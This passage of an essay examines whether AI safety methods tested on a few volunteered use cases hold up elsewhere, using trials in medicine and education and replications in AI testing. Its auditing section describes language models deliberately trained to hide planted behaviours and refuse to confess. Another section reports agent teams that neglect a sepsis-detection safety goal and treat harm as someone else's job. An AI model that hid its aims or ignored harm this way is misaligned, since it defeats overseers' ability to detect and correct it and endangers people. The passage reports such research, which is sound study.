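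Opower's letters work in much the same way whoever sends them, but surgery depends far more on who performs it, and most safety methods are closer to surgery in this respect. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use almost doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some patients there.

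*Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations* (Vaganay, 2016) describes a trial of this operation whose organisers initially rejected 40% of the surgeons who applied and later excluded surgeons whose patients had bad outcomes. An analysis of 46 sets of cases published in the following five years found that deaths from the operation were eight times as common as in the trial.

The organisers had a legitimate reason for their choice, since it let them learn what the operation achieves when surgeons do it well. But they would have been wrong to quote the result to a patient of an average surgeon.

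### Selection can also hide an effect

Site selection doesn't always make a programme look better than it is. Bell, Orr and colleagues tested the effect of site selection in *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively*, using Reading First, an American programme to improve reading in schools. They had data from every school district in 15 states, so they could estimate the programme's average effect on pupils' achievement. For each of about a dozen other education studies, they then estimated the effect of Reading First in only the districts that had taken part in that study. The difference between the two estimates shows how wrong an evaluation of Reading First would have been if it had used the kind of district that usually ends up in such studies.

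In results published in 2016, Olsen and colleagues found that an education programme had a significantly smaller effect in the kinds of districts that usually join evaluations than in all the districts it funded (recounted in Olsen, 2022, *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies*). A typical evaluation would therefore have made the programme look less effective than it was. Olsen notes that education trials tend to include districts that are larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average, because researchers approach sites that are likely to agree or that can supply many pupils. This explains why the samples were unusual, but not which of these features made the programme less effective.

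Allcott suggests another way selection could lower a result. An organisation keen to try new programmes may already have several good ones, which leaves less for an additional programme to improve. For example, a company with excellent testing might volunteer for a trial of a new AI safety method and gain almost nothing from it, while a company with poor testing would have gained a lot.

Vaganay's own study looked for selection in the other direction, testing the hypothesis that officials would favour districts likely to enhance a programme's effect. It covered 68 employment and welfare pilots that the British government ran in England between 1997 and 2010. Vaganay ranked the 40 Jobcentre Plus districts by how many unemployed claimants moved into work each month and, for later pilots, by how well each district met its targets. Neither ranking was significantly related to the choice of pilot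 districts. This was true even for pilots of reforms that the government had already promised to introduce everywhere, where officials had the most reason to want a good result.

The choice of districts was far from random. Birmingham and Solihull hosted 26 pilots, while Hampshire and the Isle of Wight hosted five. Officials favoured densely populated districts and those with many benefit claimants, and chose fewer districts in London and the South than in the North. Reports on only 13 of the 68 pilots discussed whether the districts were representative.

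Vaganay's finding is good evidence that people who run trials don't always choose the places that will make them succeed. It is weaker evidence that the pilots' results were unbiased, because Vaganay measured the performance of districts, not the effects of the programmes. A new programme might add little at a job centre that already finds work for most of its clients.

The formula also shows how the pilots differ from most trials of AI safety methods. Every district took part in at least five pilots, so no part of England was always left out. If we treat how often each district took part as its chance of inclusion, the coefficient of variation of those chances is at most about 0.8, compared with 1.5 in the monitor example. The government owned the job centres and could place pilots in many of them, although it often asked for volunteers. A research programme can't make companies host its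 trials.

### Bias inside a test set

Selection can produce the same error within a single use case if the test inputs are easier to judge than those the system receives in operation. Medical researchers have measured this for diagnostic tests. A convenient way to evaluate a test is to try it on patients already known to have the disease and on a separate group of healthy people. But doctors use the test on people with suspicious symptoms, many of whom have a mild form of the disease or another illness that resembles it.

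Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, compared evaluations that used separate groups of sick and healthy people with evaluations on the patients for whom doctors would normally order the test. Evaluations with separate groups gave a diagnostic odds ratio about three times as high. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. If a test appears to classify 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy correctly, dividing its odds ratio by three lowers both figures to about 84%.

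Test sets for monitors can have the same flaw if they consist of corrupted images, because a badly corrupted image, like advanced disease in a patient, is easy to detect. Suppose the invented monitor detects 98% of inputs that are obviously unfamiliar and 58% of borderline ones. If 80% of the unfamiliar inputs in the test set are obvious, it detects 90% of them overall. If only half are obvious in operation, the same monitor in the same factory detects 78%.

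The choice of familiar inputs also matters. If engineers leave out ordinary images that are dark or dirty because nobody is sure how to label them, the monitor has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. An adopter then sees a detection rate that is too high and a false alarm rate that is too low.

The selection of companies and the selection of test inputs can bias the conclusion in the same direction. A company with a tidy archive of clearly labelled images is more likely to volunteer a use case, and the same archive makes an easy test set. Choosing harder inputs would fix the test set, but companies without tidy archives would still be missing from the study.

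### Which mechanisms are plausible for AI use cases

None of these measurements concern AI safety methods. Nobody seems to have tried one method at enough companies, including reluctant ones, to estimate the correlation in the formula. The case for expecting bias in AI trials therefore rests on analogy with electricity, schools, surgery and diagnosis, and it is stronger for some mechanisms than for others.

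Selection on skill is the most plausible bias. Companies that met Confiance.ai's conditions on data and staff time probably also have engineers who can adapt a method to their system. This should matter a lot for methods that need careful tuning or extensive documentation, and very little for a tool that runs without adjustment.

Trials and later adoption also differ in who applies the method. The World Bank post describes several statistical methods for adjusting for differences between sites, but reports finding no quantitative work on differences in how a programme is implemented. In AI trials these differences are likely to be large, since the inventors of a method often install it, interpret its output and fix it when it breaks. Recruiting more typical companies wouldn't remove them if the inventors did this work at every company.

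Interest in safety could bias results as environmentalism did at Opower. A client that cares about AI ethics, like the public body in the POLARIS trial, is more likely to agree to a study, and its staff are more likely to act on what the method finds. This would inflate results for methods that depend on people's reactions, such as monitors whose alarms an operator has to investigate. It would have less effect on a detection rate calculated from stored images.

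Researchers may also start where they expect the largest gains, as the utilities did with heavy users. The developer of a testing tool like AIMOS, for example, will look for use cases in which engineers can predict how the output should change. This choice is reasonable, and it biases the conclusion only if the developer then recommends the tool for applications where engineers can't make that prediction.

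Other features of AI trials could make a method look less effective than it is. Confiance.ai only accepted cases in which some authority had objected to the AI feature, so it may have collected cases in which people were unusually hard to convince. Large companies with experienced safety teams may also have few faults left for a new method to find.

The same use cases can overstate how well a method works on one measure and understate it on another. Suppose a careful company that volunteers for a trial has 100 dangerous errors a year, and the monitor catches 90 of them. A careless company that would never volunteer has 500, and the monitor would catch 400. Applied to the careless company, the trial's results would overstate the detection rate (90% instead of 80%) and understate the number of errors the monitor could prevent each year (90 instead of 400).

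## What happened when AI safety methods were tried on other cases?

A few research groups have taken a safety method that worked in one setting and tried it with a different simulator, dataset, model or task. These studies can show how much a result changes when a known feature of the case changes. None of the groups went back to companies that had refused to take part, so the studies don't measure the bias that comes from relying on volunteers.

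### One scenario search in two simulators

PeVi is a camera-based system that warns drivers about pedestrians in front of the car. Researchers had already used a search program with the commercial simulator PreScan to find situations in which PeVi fails. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) repeated the search in Pro-SiVIC, a simulator from another company, to see whether the results would be the same.

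In every scenario a car drives down a straight street while a pedestrian crosses from the right. Five numbers define the scenario: the car's speed, and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. The program runs ten scenarios and keeps those in which the pedestrian comes closest to the car in distance or time. It combines and alters these to make new ones, and repeats this for 150 minutes. The researchers count a safety violation if the car hits or nearly hits the pedestrian and PeVi has failed to detect them.

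Forty runs of the search in each simulator produced 400 final scenarios per simulator. There were 229 safety violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Judged by these totals, the method worked almost equally well in both.

The researchers then replayed each simulator's scenarios in the other one. Of the 229 violations from PreScan, only 78 (34%) were also violations in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the others, the car no longer came close to the pedestrian, and in the remaining 45 it did, but PeVi detected the person. Another 38 scenarios changed from a successful detection to a violation. In total, the verdict changed for 189 of the 400 scenarios. Replaying Pro-SiVIC's scenarios in PreScan gave much better agreement. Of the 236 violations, 212 (90%) recurred, and only 24 verdicts changed.

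The explanations for the failures also differed between the simulators. In PreScan, the best predictor of a violation was a car speed above 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, most violations involved a pedestrian walking faster than a very slow pace and at certain angles to the road. The only general conclusion that held in both simulators was that PeVi fails at car speeds of 72 km/h or more.

These differences appeared even though Borg and colleagues had made the task easy to transfer. They used the same version of PeVi and the same search settings, and they removed buildings and shadows from the street. The remaining differences between the simulators included the physics, the simulated sensors and the pedestrian, who was a man swinging his arms in PreScan and a woman running like a sprinter in Pro-SiVIC. They compared the simulators only with each other, not with a real car, so nobody knows which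 verdicts were right.

Whether the method transferred therefore depends on what an engineer wants from it. Both simulators would give the same answer about whether PeVi has serious weaknesses, but an engineer who wants a list of faults to fix could spend months on failures that exist in only one of them. The evidence for the search itself is also weaker in the new simulator, Pro-SiVIC. The original study showed that the search beats random testing, but Borg and colleagues didn't repeat that comparison.

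Moving the method took considerable work. The lead developer of the original study helped during a two-month research visit, and the team had to deal with a connection that lost a fifth of the simulator's messages. A company without the developer's help might get worse results from the same search.

### Searching with several simulators at once

One response to such disagreements is to look only for failures that occur in more than one simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) built a search that runs every scenario in two simulators and favours roads on which the car leaves its lane in both. They tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. All three systems had driven 16 ordinary roads in every simulator without failing, so any disagreement between simulators would arise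 on harder roads.

To check whether a failure was specific to a simulator, the researchers replayed it five times in each simulator that the search hadn't used. They called it valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 47% of the failures found with a single simulator were valid, compared with 70% for the new method and 65% for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then merges the results.

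The improvement from 47% to 70% is partly due to how failures were checked. Failures from a single simulator had to recur in two other simulators, while failures from the paired search had to recur in only one because the search had already used the other two. If each replay confirmed 70% of failures independently, two replays would confirm only 49%. Real simulators aren't independent, so this doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain a lot of it. The comparison with the earlier two-simulator method is fairer, and there the improvement is five percentage points.

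The averages also don't show how much the result depended on the system being tested. When BeamNG and Donkey were paired, 99% of the failures were valid for one lane-keeping system and 98% for another, but only 26% for the third. The best pair for the third system was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%. A company that chose its pair of simulators based on results from the first two systems would have chosen the worst pair for the third.

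Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the reason is how the simulators differ. BeamNG and Donkey model the car's physics differently, which may help to expose faults in control. BeamNG and Udacity draw the scene differently, which may help to expose faults in perception. If they are right, the kind of fault a system tends to have affects how well the method works, but three systems are too few to establish that.

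The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, so that the search could skip them. For the third system, this raised the share of valid failures from 26% to 44% and doubled their number. The number changed little for the other two systems. The classifier mostly predicted disagreement for roads between clear successes and clear failures, where a small difference in physics would be expected to change the result.

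Even when simulators agree with each other, they may not match a real road, because they could all share a simplification. A failure that appears in only one simulator could also be real if that simulator models something the others leave out. Still, the authors recommend a check that takes little effort, which is to replay failures in a second simulator before acting on them.

### Neuron coverage and what it measures

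Software engineers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that run during at least one test. Tests can't reveal a fault in an instruction they never run. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same instructions on every input. In 2017 researchers proposed neuron coverage as a substitute.

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units, called neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into one output. Neuron coverage is the percentage of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold, chosen by engineers, on at least one test input. If 600 out of 1,000 neurons exceed it, coverage is 60%. One later version divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts the neurons whose output during the tests exceeds their highest output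 in training.

All of these versions assume that tests with higher coverage are better at exposing errors. Their inventors supported this assumption by adding adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool a network, to an ordinary test set. Coverage rose, but the test set had also doubled in size, as Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. When they added 5,000 ordinary images to a test set of 5,000, coverage under the section-counting version rose from 58.5% to 64.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images instead raised it to only 63.8%.

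Chen and colleagues then re-examined seven coverage measures on nine pairings of a dataset with a network. The tasks included recognising digits, photographs and spoken words, and steering a car. Four of the pairings were new to evaluations of these measures. For each pairing, they made hundreds of equal-sized test sets with different shares of adversarial inputs and checked whether coverage rose with that share.

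Neuron coverage usually didn't work when it was tried on other cases. Researchers tested 29 combinations of a network and a way of making adversarial inputs. The section-counting version had at least a moderate positive correlation in one, a weak positive one in six, no significant correlation in nine and a negative one in 13. The best version, which counts neurons pushed above their training maximum, reached a moderate correlation in only five.

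Two of the seven measures are types of surprise coverage, which is based on how much the network's reaction to an input differs from its reactions to the training data, rather than on which neurons are active. Engineers divide the range of surprise scores into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. The better of the two had at least a moderate correlation on five of the nine pairs.

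Those five successes weren't spread evenly:

| How close the pair was to the inventors' own trials | Pairs | Surprise measure held |
|---|---|---|
| Same data and same network | 2 | 2 |
| Same data, different network | 3 | 2 |
| Different data | 4 | 1 |

Nine pairs can't establish a trend, but this is the pattern to expect if a method's success depends on features of its first cases. Even on the same small colour photographs, the surprise measure worked for one network and had almost no relationship with adversarial inputs for another. Its one success on new data was in speech recognition, and its failures were on the more complex image collections. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the networks' lower accuracy on those images, because the measure relies on the class that the network predicts.

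Surprise coverage is also sensitive to the upper limit that engineers choose. Inputs scoring above this limit count as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues had set it at the highest score in the test set. When they lowered it to exclude the top 10% of scores, most of the correlations they rechecked turned negative. On handwritten digits with one kind of adversarial input, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08. The inventors had given no guidance on choosing the limit.

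On test sets with only ordinary inputs, none of the seven measures correlated even moderately with the share of inputs that caused errors. This held for all nine pairs and weakens the evidence for every measure. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of errors, which left little difference between test sets. Still, most systems encounter ordinary inputs, and the evidence that surprise coverage works comes from artificial ones.

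### When the measure is at fault

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried to fix neuron coverage with a criterion called Neural Coverage, which needs no threshold. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, and adds up the results over all layers. It did better than earlier criteria in their experiments.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object that this coverage score can fall when engineers add a test, which a coverage score should never do. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the tests with +5 and −5 come first, because all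 four count, and 100 if they come last, because the program ignores them.

The problem occurs with real test sets as well as toy examples. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and calculated the score after each shuffle. On a large photograph collection, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest for the same tests. They also found that the last layer of the network supplied more than 89% of the total in every case, so we can learn very little about the other layers from the score.

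Kim and colleagues' objection to the original evidence may matter more. To show that Neural Coverage works, Yuan and colleagues had to decide in advance which test sets deserved a high score. They assumed, among other things, that an ordinary test set should score higher than a set of images altered slightly without changing the network's answers. Kim and colleagues tested this with 101 deliberately damaged networks. The ordinary tests exposed 44 of them and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumed ranking doesn't always hold.

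Kim and colleagues used the same data and network designs as the original study, so their result casts doubt on the evidence for the original cases rather than showing that the method failed to transfer. Testing the criterion on ten more datasets with the same assumed rankings would have repeated the error each time. Kim and colleagues don't extend their critique to a second experiment, which used Neural Coverage to guide the creation of new test inputs and which they call properly designed.

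### Which inputs should people label first?

Companies often have far more test inputs than they can afford to label. Labelling ImageNet, a collection of photographs, took more than 49,000 workers about nine years (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019, *DeepGini*). Test prioritisation ranks unlabelled inputs so that people first examine those the network is most likely to get wrong.

Engineers run the network on every input, which costs little, and give each input a score. The methods differ only in how they compute this score. The engineers then sort the inputs by score, and people label them from the top of the list until the money runs out.

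Engineers can use neuron coverage to order test inputs, either by putting those with the highest coverage first or by repeatedly choosing the input that adds the most new coverage. Feng and colleagues point out that neither method works well with some versions of coverage. Either every input has the same coverage, or about 1% of the inputs are enough to reach the maximum and the rest are left in no useful order.

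Their alternative, DeepGini, uses only the probabilities that the network assigns to the possible classes:

**score = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities)**

If the network gives two classes 50% each, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Inputs the network is less certain about come earlier in the queue.

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, checked whether DeepGini's advantage held elsewhere. They wrote their own code without consulting the original, designed their own networks and trained each one 100 times. They kept three of the four image datasets and replaced the other with film reviews, which a network classified as positive or negative. They also compared DeepGini with 38 other ways of ordering inputs, including some very simple ones.

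The usual measure of success is the average percentage of faults detected. It is about 50% for a random order and approaches 100% if nearly all the errors come first. These are some of the results on ordinary test data:

| Data | DeepGini | 1 minus the highest probability | Distance-based surprise | Neuron boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 98.2% | 92.5% | 56.9% |
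| Clothing | 86.4% | 86.4% | 76.7% | 42.9% |
| Small colour photographs | 70.9% | 70.8% | 61.2% | 49.6% |
| Film reviews | 73.5% | 73.5% | 66.2% | 60.1% |

DeepGini beat the coverage methods on all four datasets, although its inventors had measured this kind of performance only on handwritten digits. The ranking therefore carried over to new images, new networks and text, but DeepGini's advantage over a random order fell from 48 points on digits to between 21 and 24 points on colour photographs and film reviews. An adopter could rely on the digit results to choose a method, but might save much less labelling than those results suggested.

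The replication also found that subtracting the network's highest probability from 1 worked just as well as DeepGini's formula. With only two classes, as in the film reviews, the two scores always rank the reviews in the same order, because both fall as the highest probability rises. The film reviews therefore show that this kind of score works on text, but they couldn't have shown a difference between these two.

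A more elaborate method did less well on the new case. It runs the network 200 times with some neurons switched off at random and checks how much the answers vary. Weiss and Tonella say it has a better theoretical foundation than the simple scores. It reached 97.4% on digits but only 60.4% on film reviews, 13 points behind the simple scores.

Weiss and Tonella also changed the harder test inputs. Feng and colleagues had used adversarial inputs, which are typically images changed just enough for the network to choose a wrong class. The network then gives two classes similar probabilities, which is the pattern DeepGini is designed to detect. On handwritten digits, DeepGini had scored more than 98% with adversarial inputs, but it scored 87.8% when Weiss and Tonella used images with realistic corruption. The original test set had made DeepGini look better, just as a diagnostic test looks better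 when it is tried on obviously sick patients.

DeepGini gave less clear results in its other proposed use, choosing which inputs to add to the training data. It usually beat the coverage and surprise methods on images, though sometimes by a very small margin. But on film reviews with corrupted text, two surprise-based methods clearly did better. Weiss and Tonella suggest that the move from images to text, or the different kind of corruption, may explain this. The purpose is also different, since an input the network is unsure about isn't necessarily under-represented in the training data. So a method can transfer to a new case for one purpose but not for another.

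### Auditing tools on models with planted behaviours

One important safety method for large language models is the alignment audit, a search for behaviour that a model hides or that its developers didn't intend. Testing an auditing tool requires models that are known to hide something, and researchers used to have only a handful. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 by training copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

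The researchers taught half of the models their behaviour through example conversations and the other half through invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

The auditor was another language model that could chat with the target and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if one was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

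The best tool raised the auditor's success rate to 58%. It used a helper model to write many varied texts and had the target continue them outside the usual chat format. But on models trained with documents, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time, whichever method had taught them not to confess. On models trained with conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. A team that tested only document-trained models could therefore have run the experiment correctly and reported a success rate above 80%.

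Tools that examine the inside of a model also had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. Two of these tools used steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal signals to change its behaviour. One, derived from prompts that make models confess, was among the most useful internal tools. The other, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Steering vectors are therefore too varied to validate as a single method.

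An auditing tool's results can depend heavily on its test inputs. Petri is an existing auditing program that turns short instructions into long conversations. The auditor did slightly worse overall with summaries of Petri's conversations than with chat alone. With the summaries, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone, but it identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's default instructions, which mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. Different instructions might have reversed some of these results.

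How the tools were tuned may explain part of their weak performance on the hardest models. The researchers developed them on 12 of the models, all of which had the weaker training against confession. They also chose between versions of a tool by checking whether its output contained useful evidence, which takes far fewer resources than running full audits. Some tools that did well on this check didn't help the auditor, because it used them too little, couldn't pick out the relevant evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

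A larger uncertainty is whether planted behaviours resemble those that would arise by accident. Varying the training method reduces this problem because it exposes tools that work on only one kind of planted behaviour, but it can't remove the problem, since researchers chose every behaviour and training method.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities have the same weakness. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and the ability to self-replicate. Three of them scored each study independently, and none of the 19 was rated high for external validity. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to create realistic enough conditions for studying the most dangerous properties. Developers of detection methods may therefore have to rely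 on artificial examples of the behaviour they most want to detect.

### Safety measures for teams of AI agents

Some methods aim to change how AI agents behave rather than detect a problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why a team of agents can act less safely than a single agent built on the same model, and which measures help. They used two software projects and ten tasks that involved writing a consulting proposal, and repeated the work with five of Anthropic's models.

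In one software project, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager, who divided up the work, and eight programmers. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both on the test data, so the result showed which goal the agents had favoured.

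With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models generally had larger gaps on this task, but not on the other tasks. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. A company couldn't have predicted from one task how a team would behave on another, even with the same model.

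The researchers tried a group chat and several forms of review on the sepsis task, including reviews with explicit instructions to look for safety problems, but none reliably closed the gap. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and with the authority to change anyone's code, worked on three of the five models but gave uneven results on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Only combining the safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager worked reliably on all five.

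Srinivasan and colleagues have some evidence for why it works to give one agent both the duty and the power to act, which makes the result easier to extend to other cases. They had a language model read the agents' transcripts and found that agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system. When these agents noticed harm, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job. Combining duty and power in one agent addresses this directly. The researchers report that the combination was also the most reliable way to restore safe behaviour across the wider study.

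Testing on two kinds of work is better than testing on one, but these two have a lot in common. In both, agents produce something that a person could inspect before anyone uses it. A safety lead might be much less effective in a team that runs a live network or trades on a market, where harm can occur before the lead has checked the work. The agents also knew the safety goal from the start, whereas in many real projects the main difficulty is that nobody has recognised the danger.

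The teams were also unusually uniform. Every agent in a team used the same model, all the models came from one developer, and no agent had hostile aims. The tests didn't cover companies that mix models from several suppliers. Earlier researchers had found a gap between teams and single agents on both software projects. Choosing those projects was reasonable for finding out what closes the gap, but it can't show how often teams need such measures.

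### Which results transferred?

The results can be sorted by what happened when researchers changed the case:

| Method | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple uncertainty scores for ordering test inputs | Data, networks, type of input | Transferred, with a smaller benefit on harder data |
| Safety lead with a written specification | Model and task | Transferred within one developer's models and two kinds of work |
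| Scenario search for driving | Simulator | Transferred in part: similar totals, often different failures |
| Search with two simulators | Driving system | Transferred in part: the best pair depended on the system |
| Surprise coverage | Data and networks | Transferred in part: five of nine pairs |
| Audits with generated text | How the model learned and hid its behaviour | Transferred in part: small or no gains on the hardest models |
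| Neuron coverage | Data and networks | Failed in most comparisons |
| Honesty steering for audits | How the model learned and hid its behaviour | Failed: it made audits less successful |

Results most often transfer only in part. For uncertainty scores, the ranking of methods changed less between cases than the size of the benefit did, and for the scenario search, the number of failures changed less than the list of failures. Other people's results are therefore more useful to a company choosing between two methods than to one that needs to know how many faults it will miss.

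The failures had different causes. Neuron coverage failed mainly because of how success was measured. Its inventors let the size of the test set change along with its contents, so there was probably never much of an effect to transfer. The difference between the PreScan and Pro-SiVIC results is also a measurement problem, because whether a scenario counts as a failure depends on the simulator. Testing on more use cases doesn't help with this kind of problem unless researchers also improve the measure.

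Poor tuning is a more hopeful explanation, because an adopter can retune a method. Tuning clearly matters for surprise coverage, where one setting could reverse the result, and it may matter for the auditing tools. Researchers could test this by retuning a method on part of the new case and scoring it on the rest. If performance recovers, they can still recommend the method, provided they also say that it needs retuning and what resources that takes. Few of these studies ran such a test, so it is often hard to tell whether the method itself is limited or its settings were poor.

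Honesty steering did harm on both easy and hard models, which looks more like a failure of the method, at least in the version that Sheshadri and colleagues built. Audits were weak on conversation-trained models, perhaps because those models reveal less about themselves however an auditor prompts them, or perhaps because the tools needed to be developed on harder examples.

The table can't be used to estimate a success rate for AI safety methods, because researchers choose which methods to replicate, and they can only choose those whose code or data is available or whose inventors will help. Famous methods with suspicious results are attractive to replicate, which would make failures more common among published replications than among methods in general. Other choices favour success. Borg and colleagues worked with the original developer, and Sorokin and colleagues tested their own method.

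Publication also affects which results are available. Uuk and colleagues selected studies partly for their influence, and acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many striking positive findings because null results attract less attention. Replications could be biased the other way, since a failure to reproduce a well-known result is often more interesting than a success.

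## What can a handful of use cases establish?

Researchers seldom try one safety method on more than a dozen use cases. To learn from so few, they can either treat them as a sample and calculate what it implies about the target population, or work out why the method succeeded and ask where else the same reasons hold.

### Six successes out of six

Suppose the research group with the invented monitor decides in advance that success means detecting at least 80% of unfamiliar inputs with an acceptable rate of false alarms. It draws six use cases at random from the target population, and the monitor succeeds in all six.

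If the monitor would succeed in a share p of the population, the chance of n successes in a row is p^n. With p at 50%, six successes would occur only 1.6% of the time, so the true share is probably higher. With p at 61%, they would occur 5% of the time. Statisticians conventionally stop at 5% and call this value of p the 95% lower bound:

**lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)**

| Use cases, all successful | 95% lower bound on the share of successes |
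|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 13 | 79% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A method that succeeds in six use cases out of six could therefore still fail in almost four applications out of ten. The bound is pessimistic rather than a best guess, but anyone who recommends a safety method for general use should take it into account.

Medical researchers use the mirror image of this formula when they see no side effects in a small trial. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, give the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is no higher than 28%, which is only slightly below 31%. The result justifies a larger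 trial, but Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such limited data that a treatment is harmless. Six successful use cases are likewise a good reason to continue testing.

If the monitor fails in one of six use cases, the bound falls from 61% to 42%. With one failure, the group would need 93 use cases instead of 59 to reach 95%. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) works out such numbers for machines that detect hidden contraband. It notes that very strict requirements can make the number of tests impossibly large, and recommends looking for another kind of verification when that happens.

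### Why the bound doesn't apply to volunteers

Gilliam and colleagues assume that the trials are independent and have the same probability of success. Random draws from a large population meet these conditions, but volunteered use cases don't, because of case selection bias.

Suppose again that only 4 in 13 companies would volunteer, and that the group picks six of those willing companies at random. The bound of 61% then applies only to companies that would volunteer. If the monitor failed at all the others, the bound for all companies would be only 19%. With 59 successful volunteers instead of six, the bound for volunteers would rise to 95%, but the bound for all companies would rise only to 29%. Nobody expects the monitor to fail at every company that declines, but the trial provides no evidence against that possibility.

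The use cases may also not be independent. If one carmaker supplied all six from welding lines with the same cameras and the same engineers, the group would have close to a single use case, and the lower bound after one success is 5%.

### Predicting the result at the next company

Counting successes throws away information, since detection rates of 81% and 96% both count as successes. A company deciding whether to install the monitor would rather know what detection rate to expect.

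Suppose the six detection rates were 81%, 85%, 91%, 91%, 96% and 96%, and each test set was large enough to make these figures almost exact. The mean is 90% and the between-case standard deviation is 6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty about the mean, is 6 divided by the square root of 6, or 2.45 points.

From these figures the group can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which runs from about 84% to 96%. Readers often take this as the range within which the next result will fall, but it only describes uncertainty about the average. The range for a new use case is the prediction interval, which Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed for combining medical studies in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009):

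**mean ± t × √(between-case variance + squared standard error)**

The between-case variance is the square of the between-case standard deviation. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and accounts for having only a rough estimate of the variation from a few use cases. It depends on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of use cases minus two. For six use cases, t is 2.78, and the calculation is 90 ± 2.78 × √(36 + 6), or 90 ± 18 points.

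This interval runs from 72% to 108%, but a detection rate cannot exceed 100%. The formula assumes that detection rates follow a symmetrical bell curve, which is impossible when the average is so close to the maximum. The usual remedy is to convert each rate to a scale without a maximum, such as the logarithm of the odds (inputs detected divided by inputs missed), calculate the interval on that scale and convert its ends back to percentages. For these six rates, this gives an interval from 55% to 99%. A company that read only "90% on average" might not expect a rate as low as 55%.

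The choice of scale matters in practice, and *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* is about finding suitable scales for measures of how well prediction models perform. Statisticians also disagree about the multiplier. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, find no convincing theoretical basis for subtracting two. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, subtracts one in its current handbook. Subtracting one would reduce the 18 points in the monitor example to 16.7, which wouldn't change anyone's decision.

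A more serious problem is that an interval based on a few cases is unreliable. Mátrai and colleagues simulated thousands of sets of studies and checked what share of the true effects each interval covered. With five studies whose effects varied a lot, the method that performed best on average covered more than 99% of the true effects in 60% of the simulations, but only 20% to 60% of them in a few others. Average coverage was about 95%, but a research group has only one interval and can't tell whether its coverage is high or low.

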